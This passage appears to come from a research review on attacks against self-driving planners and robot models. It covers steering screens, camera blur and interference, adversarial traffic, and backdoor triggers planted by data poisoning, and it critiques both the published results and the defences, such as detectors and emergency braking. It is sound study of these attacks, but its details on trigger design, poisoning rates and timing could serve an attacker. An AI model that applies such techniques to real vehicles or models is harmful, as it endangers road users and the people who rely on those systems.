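A fixed patch can influence the car only once, and briefly. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a screen on the back of a vehicle driving about 12 metres ahead of the target. A rear-facing camera tracks how the target responds. If the target begins to turn off the attacker's route, the screen switches to a pattern that steers it back. In the equation above, the attacker keeps adjusting b to cancel the car's own corrections.

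The attacker's aim was to lead the car to a chosen destination without crashing it. In CARLA this worked on 34 of 39 routes against each of two planners, TCP and the vision-language planner SimLingo. TCP was diverted on all 13 routes with one junction, 11 of 13 with two and 10 of 13 with three. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to the planner's attempts to return to its own route, which it can make again at each junction. Some of the failures were simulator crashes, so the figure of 34 may slightly understate the attack's success. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights. Patches optimised on one version of TCP also led a version with different weights and a partly different design along the attacker's entire route.

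The diversions show that a planner can keep correcting itself and still end up in the wrong place if the attacker can keep responding. They don't establish that feedback defeats the GPS rule that stopped the fixed patches, because the rule may have differed between the two studies. The studies used different releases of CARLA, and Sun and colleagues worked with versions of TCP adapted to newer benchmarks.

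### Safety functions outside the planner

Production cars often have emergency braking that works separately from the software that steers. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined how much this helps by running OpenPilot, a camera-based driver assistance system with more than 10,000 users, in a closed-loop simulator. They altered the output of OpenPilot's neural network by amounts that earlier patch attacks had achieved, rather than rendering patches. One alteration made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 metres further away, and another bent the planned path slightly.

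Without safety functions, every attacked run ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. Even without an attack, OpenPilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs when the vehicle ahead braked to a stop.

Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by the false distances when it had its own sensor, but only 19% when it relied on the same corrupted data as the rest of the system. A simulated driver who took 2.5 seconds to react prevented 40%. Braking with its own sensor was less effective against the bent path, preventing 41% of accidents. The simulated driver prevented 48% of these with a 2.5-second reaction time and 77.5% when reacting within one second.

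Safety functions can also interfere with each other. When both attacks ran together, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding independent emergency braking and a check that limits extreme commands reduced this to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the braking system, which takes priority over the driver. Their results suggest that the command check matters at least as much, because the driver and the check without any emergency braking prevented only 38%.

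### Blur, interference and ghost objects

Wong and colleagues' attacker has the weights of the image network. In Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, the attacker has no access to the agent at all and can't even send it test images. The team adapted three existing attacks on cameras:

- Sound waves disturb the motion sensors of the camera's image stabiliser, which then blurs the picture.
- Electromagnetic interference reaches the camera's circuits and leaves coloured strips across the image.
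- A digital attack adds faint traces of objects that aren't there. The attacker prepares them in advance without using the target agent, and the change to any pixel stays within a budget of 4 or 8 steps.

All three attacks were simulated by editing the camera images, without a loudspeaker or transmitter. The agents were TransFuser and InterFuser, which both use a laser scanner alongside their cameras, and the scanner data was left unaltered. InterFuser also has a safety controller that restricts its commands according to the objects and traffic rules it has detected. Each agent drove one 1,130-metre route in dense CARLA traffic at 20 frames per second.

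Without an attack, TransFuser had a perfect driving score of 100. InterFuser scored 74.2. It committed no violations but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The table gives the scores under attack by number of frames altered.

| Attack | TransFuser: every frame | TransFuser: every 4th | TransFuser: every 11th | InterFuser: every frame | InterFuser: every 4th | InterFuser: every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
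| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, budget 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, budget 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Under continuous blur, TransFuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. InterFuser got stuck after 9%, after spending almost half of its driving outside its lane. The clean laser data were evidently not enough for either agent to drive safely. Blurring fewer frames impaired both agents less, as one would expect if they recover between blurred frames.

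The other rows are much harder to interpret. Strong interference on every fourth frame left TransFuser with a perfect score, while the same interference on every eleventh frame cut it to 21.6. InterFuser did better under some attacks than with no attack, because under those attacks it happened to finish the route in time. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a distortion covers something important at a critical moment. Chance explains the results at least as well, because each score appears to come from a single run, the simulator is partly random, and one collision with a vehicle lowers a perfect score to 60.

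A low score doesn't always mean a crash. Under strong continuous interference, TransFuser scored 0.3 because it covered only about three metres of the route, with no recorded collisions. Under blur, it scored almost the same, 0.1, but had 11 collisions.

InterFuser lost less performance than TransFuser in most settings, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller. That is plausible, but the two agents differ in other ways, and they did not test InterFuser with the controller switched off. Wong and colleagues' experiment with TCP is better evidence that software that runs after the planner can reduce an attack's effect.

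### Detecting the altered frames

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, AD², that works alongside the agent and needs no access to its internal data. Its input is the current and previous images from three cameras. The cameras' views overlap, so an object should look consistent across them, and in normal driving little changes in the twentieth of a second between images. A small network learns to recognise when consistency across cameras or over time is missing, and labels the current images as clean or as affected by one of the three attacks.

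The AD² detector made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training. CyberDet, an earlier detector, reached 98.1% accuracy with about 20 times as many parameters. AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per sample, easily fast enough for driving.

The perfect result on this test is limited evidence that AD² would detect other attacks, because it had trained on the same three. General anomaly detectors, trained only on clean images, detected the blur attack perfectly but did little or no better than chance on the other two. An unfamiliar attack might therefore evade AD² as well. Sahu and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and argue that shaping sound or radio waves precisely enough to evade it would be difficult, but this argument is weaker for the ghost objects, which are digital.

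The team also tested the detector on only 1,780 clean samples, which is few for a system that would run constantly. They saw no false alarms, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, or roughly one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second. They did not connect the detector to an agent, so its effect on driving scores is unknown. They leave the response to an alarm, such as switching to a backup controller that parks the car, to future work.

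### Adversarial traffic

An attacker can also drive badly near the target, without altering the images or the training data. The manoeuvre creates the danger directly, unlike manoeuvres that trigger a backdoor.

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) alters scenes from nuScenes recordings so that another vehicle makes an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in, tailgating or blocking the lane. It picks a vehicle from a recorded scene and uses a diffusion model trained on human driving to generate many possible paths for it. It then favours paths that come close to the target car without hitting anything, adds small variations to the best ones, and repeats the process. A video generator renders the altered scene for all six cameras.

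Xu and colleagues kept only scenes in which the target could follow its original recorded path without a collision, so every scene has at least one safe solution. They tested UniAD, VAD, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, which has six typical paths for each navigation command. The table shows how often the planned path would hit something, averaged over planning horizons of one, two and three seconds.

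| Planner | Original recordings | Same scenes, re-rendered | Adversarial scenes | Increase over re-rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | 12 times |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | 19 times |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% | 7 times |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% | 10 times |

The re-rendered scenes are the fairer baseline because artificial images alone slightly raised the collision rates. The published increases are measured against the original recordings and are larger for all four planners. The effect is still substantial against the re-rendered scenes, and it depends on choosing the manoeuvre carefully. In a smaller test with 20 starting scenes, UniAD's collision rate was 6.17% with the full search and 0.80% when the system neither scored nor refined the paths.

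One failure occurred without any camera fault or hidden pattern. A car in the right-hand lane overtook the target. UniAD predicted that the car would turn right, as cars in that lane usually do in the training data, and did not give way.

Challenger's tests are open-loop, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of the paper, so they don't credit a planner for braking half a second later or penalize it for putting itself in danger.

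### Adversarial traffic with the loop closed

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a closed-loop platform in which a traffic simulator moves the vehicles and an image generator produces realistic camera views. The platform runs each of 500 traffic segments from Waymo's recordings twice. In the first run, the planner drives while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The system then considers 32 likely paths for one nearby vehicle and selects one that would hit the planner's car early, favouring paths that are smooth and typical of human driving. The vehicle follows that path in the second run.

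| Planner and traffic | No-collision score | Segments completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, normal | 0.892 | 86.7% | 0.683 |
| UniAD, adversarial | 0.550 | 39.8% | 0.356 |
| VAD, normal | 0.854 | 80.6% | 0.615 |
| VAD, adversarial | 0.574 | 40.8% | 0.340 |

Geng and colleagues report a no-collision score instead of a collision rate. If every collision counts fully against that score, the collision rate rose from about 11% to 45% for UniAD and from 15% to 43% for VAD. These figures can't be compared directly with Challenger's, which count single plans instead of drives. They also don't show that closed-loop simulation makes adversarial traffic more dangerous, because the manoeuvres are harsher than Challenger's too. Challenger rejects paths that hit the car, while this platform searches for them, and its selection rule doesn't require that the planner could have avoided the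 crash. A careful human driver might also have failed to avoid some of the collisions.

The simulation also made driving harder by giving the planners new images only twice a second, which left little time to react. UniAD detected objects less accurately in the generated images, scoring 18.5 on a standard measure, compared with 37.9 on real images. Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the traffic rather than image quality. The normal runs also used generated images, which supports this explanation, but poor detection could do more harm when a vehicle suddenly cuts in than when traffic flows steadily.

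### Could a real car drive like this?

Both systems are designed to keep the manoeuvres realistic. Challenger runs each path through a simple model of how a car steers and accelerates. Geng and colleagues' system penalises abrupt changes in acceleration and gives more weight to paths to which a prediction model assigns a higher probability.

*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that peak acceleration in 41.9% of Challenger's scenarios exceeded 9.43 m/s², its estimate of the most that tyres can deliver on the road. The figure was 2.4% for SafeMVDrive, another generator, and 3.3% for Xie and colleagues' own system. These results come from the developers of a rival system, and a peak can reflect one brief jump in an otherwise normal path. Still, the finding makes sense, because Challenger uses a kind of vehicle model that describes the geometry of steering and ignores tyre grip.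 Some of the extra collisions in Challenger's results may therefore involve manoeuvres that no car could perform. There is no comparable outside check of Geng and colleagues' platform.

### What each attacker has to control

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | A surface along the car's route | The weights of the image network, in Wong and colleagues' tests |
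| Blur or interference | A sound or radio source that can reach the camera | The camera's hardware weaknesses |
| Ghost objects | The camera feed | Nothing about the agent |
| Adversarial traffic | One nearby vehicle | How the target and other traffic will move |

Both adversarial traffic systems give the attacker foresight that a real driver would lack, although these attacks look like the easiest of the group because anyone with a car can cut in. Challenger plans around the recorded movements of everyone in the scene, and Geng and colleagues' attacker has already watched the planner drive the same stretch. A real driver would have to guess what others would do, and would share the risk of the collision.

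Different attacks also call for different defenses. A GPS-based rule can override a false steering direction, and a separate sensor can reveal that the vehicle ahead is closer than it appears on camera. Detecting altered images would not help against adversarial traffic, because the images are genuine. Emergency braking might still help, but much of the defense depends on the planner driving better.

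Training on dangerous encounters can reduce collisions. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) generated scenes in which another vehicle is on a collision course, paired each with a safe response, and fine-tuned two planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 of these scenes. In a separate closed-loop test, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD improved substantially in open-loop tests but only modestly in closed-loop tests.

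## Fixed visual triggers in poisoned driving data

Unlike the attacks covered so far, a backdoor changes the trained model. The simplest kind of trigger is static, such as a coloured square in the image or a traffic cone by the road. Papers on driving often say that static triggers work badly in traffic. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), for example, cites the poor robustness of pixel triggers in real driving as a reason to use the movements of other vehicles instead.

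This claim seems untested on the main camera-based planners. A search of preprints up to December 2026 found no experiment with a static trigger on UniAD, VAD, TransFuser or DiffusionDrive, and therefore no report of one failing. Tests on older networks that output only a steering angle may exist. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) describes physical objects as triggers for language-based driving models.

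*Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, comes closest to testing a backdoored planner. Li, Wang and colleagues ran the planners UniAD, VAD and TransFuser through closed-loop scenarios in CARLA. They also planted a backdoor in YOLOv5, a separate object detector, by poisoning 30% of its training data. The trigger made the detector report nonexistent objects, and its average precision for cars fell from 0.81 to 0.52. They did not poison any of the planners, so their results don't show whether a planner would have learned the trigger or braked for a car that wasn't there.

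The direct evidence therefore comes from two experiments on much smaller driving policies, which are models that choose an action for each observation they receive.

### A red square in a racing game

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) uses Car Racing, a simple game that shows the track from above. The policy receives a 96 × 96 pixel image and chooses one of five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It learns by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, from an expert program trained by reinforcement learning.

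In this clean-label attack, the team stamped a red 3 × 3 pixel square in the top left corner of some images in which the expert accelerated, and left the recorded actions unchanged. The network can learn from the road when to accelerate, but the square is a much simpler cue and always coincides with acceleration in the training data. The attacker later stamps the same square on an image where the car should turn or brake, to make it accelerate instead.

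Placing the square on 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of all the data, made the policy accelerate in response to the trigger 96.5% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30.8%. Its average reward without the trigger was 839, almost the same as the 841 for an unpoisoned policy. A patch of fixed random noise, which is harder for a reviewer to notice, made the policy accelerate 80.4% of the time. Squares larger than about 5 × 5 pixels were no more effective.

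Heavier poisoning eventually made the attack noticeable because it disrupted driving even without the trigger. That driving stayed normal until the square was on 70–80% of the acceleration images, and collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suggest unstable training as the cause. A simpler explanation is that at 100%, the training data has no examples of the expert accelerating without the square, so the policy learns not to accelerate when the square is absent.

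The attacker's control over single actions was a poor predictor of the damage. The team let the attacker show the trigger at 100 time steps per drive, and compared random timing with chosen timing.

| Trigger | Reward with no trigger shown | 100 random steps | 100 chosen steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Noise patch | 858 | 842 | 577 |

When shown at random moments, a trigger that almost always made the policy accelerate reduced its reward by less than 5%. Accelerating for one step on a straight piece of track does no harm, and the policy corrects itself at the next step. To do more damage, the attacker reads the probabilities that the policy assigns to the five actions and waits until the policy is almost certain of an action other than accelerating. This often happens where only one action is safe, such as at a sharp bend. The method therefore selects moments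 of low uncertainty, although the paper's conclusion describes them as moments of high uncertainty.

The average of −4,732 has a standard error of 1,179 across 100 drives, so the penalties varied widely, and the average doesn't show how many drives failed. The noise patch gives a smaller estimate of the effect of good timing, a loss of about a third.

This attacker doesn't need access to the weights, but must read the policy's output and edit its input during the drive. The experiment shows that a driving policy can easily learn an overlay trigger from clean-label data. However, the square keeps the same size, colour and position in every image, so the experiment doesn't test a trigger object that the car drives towards.

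### False rewards in a lane-keeping task

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang et al., 2022) poisoned logs of observations, actions and rewards for offline reinforcement learning. Three of its four tasks involve simulated walking or hopping robots. In the fourth, Carla-Lane, an agent in the CARLA simulator has to stay in its lane and avoid other vehicles. The agent's only observation is a 48 × 48 pixel colour image, and the trigger is a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the top left corner.

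The attacker can change everything in the log. BAFFLE pairs the square with a harmful action and a false high reward, because only lowering the reward for good actions when the square is present would discourage them without teaching the agent any particular bad one. To find harmful actions without access to the simulator, BAFFLE trains a second agent on the same log to earn as little reward as possible.

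Agents were trained with nine learning algorithms on data in which 10% of the records had been altered. In Carla-Lane, average performance without the trigger fell by 0.7%. When the trigger was in view for 20 steps in a row, about a tenth of a typical drive, the reported average drop was 47.4%.

That average overstates the effect on agents that could drive. The best agent trained on clean data earned a return (total reward) of 440, but five of the nine poisoned agents earned between −34 and 49 before anyone showed them the trigger. The poisoning can't explain this, given how little it changed normal performance. Because the published drops are percentages on a scale that starts at the worst agent's return of −143, one agent that went from −16 to −135 counts as a 94% loss. The other four agents had something to lose:

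| Learning algorithm | No trigger | Every 10th step | 5 steps in a row | 10 steps in a row | 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 400 | 315 | 369 | 288 | 207 |
| BCQ | 221 | 160 | 150 | 105 | 23 |
| CQL | 419 | 290 | 358 | 302 | 216 |
| IQL | 420 | 386 | 402 | 396 | 379 |

These four lost about a third of their performance on average when the trigger was shown for 20 steps in a row. Gong and colleagues conclude that no algorithm they tested is immune, although IQL came close, with a reported loss of 9%. Separate tests with unpoisoned agents showed that the square itself had little effect, so the backdoor caused most of the damage.

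Drives in Carla-Lane last about 200 steps, so a trigger shown at every tenth step appears about as often as one shown for 20 steps in a row. The 20 consecutive steps did about twice as much damage to the four agents. The simple model of a car's position error used earlier for adversarial attacks suggests why. With the same invented values (a push of 5 cm, and 80% of the error remaining after each step), twenty pushes in a row move the car about 25 cm off its line, while pushes ten steps apart never move it more than about 6 cm off because it nearly recovers between them. *BadDreamer* (2026), an attack on a model that predicts video, also worked more reliably when the trigger was visible in all four input frames.

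The driving agents lost less performance than the walking robots. Gong and colleagues suggest that the white square, which covers less than 1% of the image, may have been too small. But Kalra and colleagues' red square covered only 0.1% of a larger image and worked almost every time, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Kalra and colleagues' policy also picks from five actions, so it can switch completely from turning to accelerating, whereas the agents in Carla-Lane output continuous commands, which a weakly learned trigger might change only slightly.

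Further training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor in Carla-Lane, where performance with the trigger recovered by 1.2%. However, the trigger appeared at every 20th step in this test. At that frequency it had done limited damage even before the further training, so a large recovery was not possible.

Both experiments are closed-loop, which makes them more informative than a test on single images. But neither reports how often the car crashed, and both stamp the trigger onto the image. Gong and colleagues mention a small sign on the road as a possible physical trigger but did not test one.

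### Mud and cones in front of lane detectors

Researchers have tested physical static triggers on lane detectors, which mark the lane boundaries in a camera image. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a shapeless cluster of brown pixels that resembles mud, so that real mud of any shape could set off the backdoor. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add realistic mud or a small cone to images of the road. Their method, DBALD, places the trigger where the detector is most sensitive, so the attacker needs to know which model the victim will train.

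Liao and colleagues compared these triggers on four lane detectors, poisoning 10% of the training images. The attacks made lanes disappear, shifted them sideways or, on the city images, rotated them. The table averages the published success rates over the four detectors.

| Trigger | City images | Highway images |
|---|---|---|
| White square in a fixed position | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Shapeless brown pixels | 61.1% | 83.8% |
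| Generated mud (DBALD) | 71.8% | 90.1% |

For shifted and rotated lanes, the success rate is the share of lane points that end up within 20 pixels of the attacker's false position. Even on clean city images, the LaneATT detector placed only 74.2% of points correctly by this standard. With the mud trigger, it placed the same share at the false, shifted position, so it had learned the backdoor about as well as it had learned to find lanes. The rates for rotated lanes are harder to interpret because points near the pivot hardly move, so a detector that ignored the trigger would still score some successes.

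The team also photographed real cones on four closed roads, by day and by night, and the shifted-lane attack on LaneATT had a 57% success rate. Simulated rain, blur and partial covering of the images lowered this to 45–49%. This is decent evidence that a physical object can activate a backdoor learned from edited images, though it comes from only 100 images and one detector.

This evidence doesn't show whether the same cone would redirect a planner. Each poisoned image trains a lane detector to move particular points to exact positions, but UniAD and VAD use lanes as only one of several kinds of information and may plan much the same path when the lanes shift slightly. A lane error also has to last long enough to move the car, and may have to overcome rules like the GPS check that overrode the steering patches against TCP.

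A planner could also be easier to attack, because someone who poisons its data can falsify the recorded path directly, without relying on a false lane to change it. Only a test on a planner can show which effect matters more.

### Changing viewpoint and distance (conjectured)

Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed trigger conflicts with the constantly changing view from a moving car. An object's width in the image is proportional to its real width divided by its distance. With a typical focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cone 30 cm wide is 7.5 pixels wide at 40 metres and 30 pixels wide at 10 metres, where it covers 16 times the area. At 50 km/h, the car travels those 30 metres in just over two seconds. A backdoor learned from cones of one size in the image might work for only a small part of that time.

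However, an attacker can poison the data with triggers of many sizes and in many positions. When Liao and colleagues placed their mud at random instead of in the most sensitive positions, the shifted-lane attack on LaneATT still succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the sensitive positions and 47.4% for the fixed white square. Varying the position did not seem to hinder the attack much, at least for generated mud.

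Evidence for the shapeless trigger is mixed. Its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than the fixed square's on highway images but only 2 points higher on city images, which contain more clutter. All these rates come from separate images, so measuring the effect of viewpoint would require recording the success rate at each distance as a car approaches the same object.

### Dilution over many steps (partly measured)

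A policy keeps receiving new images and can undo a bad action with its next one. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) state in *Inject Once Survive Later* that this feedback dilutes or cancels triggers in robot control. Their attack, INFUSE, targets vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements.

The INFUSE experiments don't measure dilution, and their results suggest instead that static triggers failed because further training on clean data erased the backdoor. After that training, an ordinary static patch had an average success rate of only 7.8%, by a measure that rewards failure with the trigger and normal performance without it. INFUSE's trigger, a blue mug on the table, is also static, but it reached 95.3% under the same conditions. INFUSE confines the backdoor to the parts of the network that change least in such training.

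When the team instead put the backdoor in the parts that change most, the success rate was 10.8%. The arm received new images throughout its task in both cases, so erasure explains the difference much better than dilution. On a real arm, INFUSE had a success rate of 79.8%, although this arm completed only 29% of tasks even with an unpoisoned model.

The two driving policies provide better measurements of dilution. Random single triggers did little harm in the racing game, and spaced triggers did less harm than an unbroken series in Carla-Lane. Dilution is therefore real, but it mostly weakens brief or scattered triggers. A cone beside the road stays in view for seconds at a time, which is more like the unbroken series. If the cone activates the backdoor at most distances, there is little reason to expect dilution to make the attack fail.

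A mug on a table is an easier trigger to use than a traffic cone because it stays near the camera for the whole task. The cone is in a passing car's view only once, briefly, and the harm depends on how the car needs to drive at that moment.

### Conflicting gradients (measured in robot arms)

Another explanation is that the model never learns the backdoor properly. It has to produce different actions for two almost identical images, one with the trigger and one without. During training, each example contributes a gradient, which determines how the weights should change to reduce the error. If normal and poisoned examples produce opposing gradients, and normal examples are far more common, normal training can undo what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

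In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between gradients in OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters. Gradients at right angles score 0, and directly opposed gradients score −1. The score stayed around −0.4 for an earlier backdoor attack that they had adapted to data poisoning.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that 5% of the examples are poisoned and that both gradients have the same length. The effect of one training step on the backdoor is then proportional to

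0.05 + 0.95 × (−0.4) = −0.33,

so the step makes the backdoor weaker. With a similarity of 0, the result would be +0.05, and the backdoor would slowly get stronger. But the normal gradient shrinks as the model masters its ordinary task. In this example, the backdoor starts to gain once the normal gradient is less than about 13% as long as the backdoor's. A conflict can therefore delay a backdoor without necessarily preventing it.

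ATAAT adds a faint change to the poisoned training images to keep the two gradients nearly perpendicular. After training, the attacker needs only the visible trigger. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 83.5% of the time on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 0.8% for a plain visible patch, and the robot arm still completed 88.8% of its normal tasks. On another set of tasks, removing the faint change cut the attack's success rate from 84.7% to 3.2%.

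This is fairly strong evidence that the faint change helps, but the evidence that gradient conflict explains the other failures is weaker. Chen and colleagues say the conflict made the model collapse, and the arm completed only 4.5% of its normal tasks with the plain patch. Yet when they removed the faint change from their own attack and kept the visible trigger, the arm still completed 88.1% of normal tasks. If conflict always caused a collapse, the model should have collapsed in that test too. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models poisoned with a static patch also kept normal success rates above 90%. Something specific to the baseline attack in *ATAAT* may have caused the collapse.

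Attackers may not need to correct the gradients to avoid the conflict either. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), a newer attack on a version of OpenVLA, poisons only 1% of the data. In tests without gradient correction, its success rate was between 74.6% and 82.6%, depending on how the attacker combined two sets of added weights. The attack requires control of the training itself, a much stronger assumption than access to the data.

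In driving, how much the conflict matters probably depends on the type of poisoning. Kalra and colleagues' clean-label attack largely avoids it, because accelerating was the correct action in every image with the red square. BAFFLE attaches wrong actions to the trigger and still planted working backdoors in small networks. Nobody appears to have measured the gradients in a camera-based planner.

### Reliance on the car's own speed (conjectured)

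Many planners receive the car's speed and recent motion as well as camera images. A planner that relies on this motion data to predict the path, a shortcut seen in nuScenes, might respond less to a trigger in its images.

The two policy experiments can't test this because their policies take only an image as input. Any claim about the shortcut's effect on backdoors is therefore speculative, and the effect may depend on what the attacker does to the labels.

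Suppose an attacker falsifies the recorded path so that the car stops suddenly on an empty road whenever a cone appears. The car's speed before the stop looks normal, so a planner that relies on speed gets these examples wrong. The cone is the only clue that can reduce this error, so training would push the planner to use it. With clean-label poisoning, the attacker might add the cone to scenes where the car was already braking. The falling speed predicts the correct path in these scenes, so using the cone reduces the error less. Reliance on speed should therefore protect a planner better against clean-label poisoning than against falsified paths.

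Using the car's speed as an input could also make a successful attack last longer. If the cone causes the car to brake, the lower speed becomes part of the next input, and a planner that tends to continue its current motion may keep driving slowly after the cone has left the view.

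## Position and braking triggers in trajectory prediction

A trigger can also be another vehicle's position or movement. Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*. They attacked a trajectory predictor, a model that forecasts where other road users will go, not a complete planner. Planning depends on these forecasts because a car will drive differently if it expects the van beside it to cut in.

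The predictor in this study, Autobot, receives a map and a list of each road user's past positions, so a trigger reaches the model exactly as the attacker performs it. UniAD and VAD make similar forecasts internally, but they work from camera images, and errors in detection and tracking could distort a trigger before it reaches the forecasting step.

### Teaching a false forecast

Autobot uses two seconds of past movement to forecast the next six. Its training set, taken from nuScenes, had 32,186 examples. Each poisoned example included an added trigger car and replaced the recorded future path of another vehicle, the target, with a false one. In the main comparison, the false path followed the target's real route but slowed down as if the driver had braked. Braking was chosen because most vehicles in nuScenes drive straight on, so it would be obvious whether the model had learned the false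 path.

The attacker can change the training data, including the recorded futures, but not the training procedure. After training, the attacker drives their own car near the target in the way the model has learned to recognise. A nearby self-driving car would then plan around a false forecast of the target's motion. Messaoud and colleagues never connected Autobot to a planner, so they didn't test how such a car would react.

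The team poisoned 10% or 30% of the examples and measured the average distance between the forecast and a reference path. When the trigger is present, the reference is the attacker's false path, so a smaller error means a stronger attack. An unpoisoned model misses the false path by roughly 8.5 metres, judging by the differences the paper reports, and misses the real paths in ordinary scenes by 3.5 metres. With the trigger present, an error near 8.5 metres therefore means the model learned almost nothing from the poison, while an error near 3.5 metres means it forecasts the false path about as accurately as it forecasts real traffic. To stay well hidden, a backdoor must also keep the error in ordinary scenes close to 3.5 metres.

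### Place against movement

The position trigger was a car placed 25 metres ahead of or behind the target. It is a static trigger because it can be recognised from a single moment. In the braking trigger, a car at a random position near the target slowed steadily to a stop within two seconds.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the error relative to the false path was 5.6 metres for the car ahead, 5.9 metres for the car behind and over 6.4 metres for the braking car. The table shows the results with 30% poisoned.

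| Trigger | Average error against the false path | Error at the end of the false path | Average error in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | about 8.5 m | about 21 m | 3.5 m |
| Car 25 m ahead or behind | about 3.4 m | about 6 m | 3.9 m |
| Braking car | 4.1 m | 8.8 m | 5.2 m |
| Fixed slow-fast-slow pattern | 2.9 m | 4.9 m | 3.8 m |

The braking trigger was harder to learn than the position trigger at both rates. It was also easier to notice, since the error in ordinary scenes rose by almost half. This conflicts with the idea that a moving trigger is always better than a static one.

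But it doesn't show that position triggers are better than movement triggers in general. The slow-fast-slow pattern is also a movement trigger, performed at a random place near the target, and it did better than the position triggers on every measure in the table. The team chose it because it was rare in nuScenes. It was also identical every time, whereas the braking pattern varied with the trigger car's speed before braking. However, the attacker has to drive at one particular speed to perform it.

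A trigger's rarity matters because ordinary examples that contain it can contradict the poisoned ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of ordinary scenes already have a car about 25 metres ahead of the target. If 10% of the data is poisoned, 10% of all examples pair that car with the false path and another 9% pair it with a normal path, so only 53% of the examples with the car show the false path. At a poisoning rate of 30%, this share rises to 81%. For a trigger that occurs in one ordinary scene in a thousand, the share would be 99% even with 10% of the data poisoned.

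Messaoud and colleagues explain the higher error in ordinary scenes in much the same way, and add that an innocent driver could set off a position trigger by accident. Ordinary braking may also have set off the braking trigger, since cars in city traffic often slow to a stop, but the team did not test this.

### A braking car in a set place

The position trigger kept the car's position fixed, while the braking trigger varied both its position and speed. Messaoud and colleagues therefore also tested a composite trigger, a car that brakes at a fixed position relative to the target.

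This worked with 5% of the data poisoned. The error against the false path was similar to the error in ordinary scenes, which rose by less than a metre. To check that the forecasts had changed, the team measured their average distance from the target's real path when the trigger was present, which grew from 3.5 to 6.7 metres. When the car could be anywhere, the model had learned braking poorly even from six times as much poisoned data, so the main difficulty was probably the varying position rather than the braking.

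The trigger car can even be behind the target. Drivers respond much less to a car behind them than to one in front, yet the model still learned the link. This gives the attacker more freedom in where to drive, but stopping from 50 km/h in two seconds is an emergency stop, with a deceleration of about 7 m/s², and a driver following the attacker might not react in time.

The forecast doesn't have to resemble the trigger. The team also taught the model to forecast a right-hand curve when the trigger car braked. With 5% of the data poisoned, the forecast's average distance from the real path rose from 3.5 to 4.6 metres, and its distance at the end of the path from 8 to 11.7 metres.

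A behavioural trigger, in which an added car copies another vehicle's movements as they happen, had the lowest average error against the false path, at 2.9 metres at 10% and 2.4 metres at 30%. At 10%, it changed the error in ordinary scenes by no more than 5 centimetres. However, its error at the end of the path was 8.2 metres at 30%, worse than for the position triggers or the slow-fast-slow pattern. The ranking of triggers therefore depends on which part of the forecast matters for planning. Messaoud and colleagues did not pursue this trigger because the attacker would need to control two cars and drive them in step.

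None of the attacks made Autobot reproduce the false path exactly. Even when every training example contained the composite trigger and the false braking, the average error stayed above two metres, so some of the error reflects Autobot's limits rather than resistance to the backdoor.

Predictors often produce several possible paths, and the usual score counts only the path closest to the reference. With five paths allowed, even an unpoisoned model came within 3.3 metres of the false braking path on average, so a low error is much weaker evidence of a backdoor in this setting. The score could also miss a backdoor that affects only the other four paths, which a cautious planner might still consider.

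### Finding the poisoned examples

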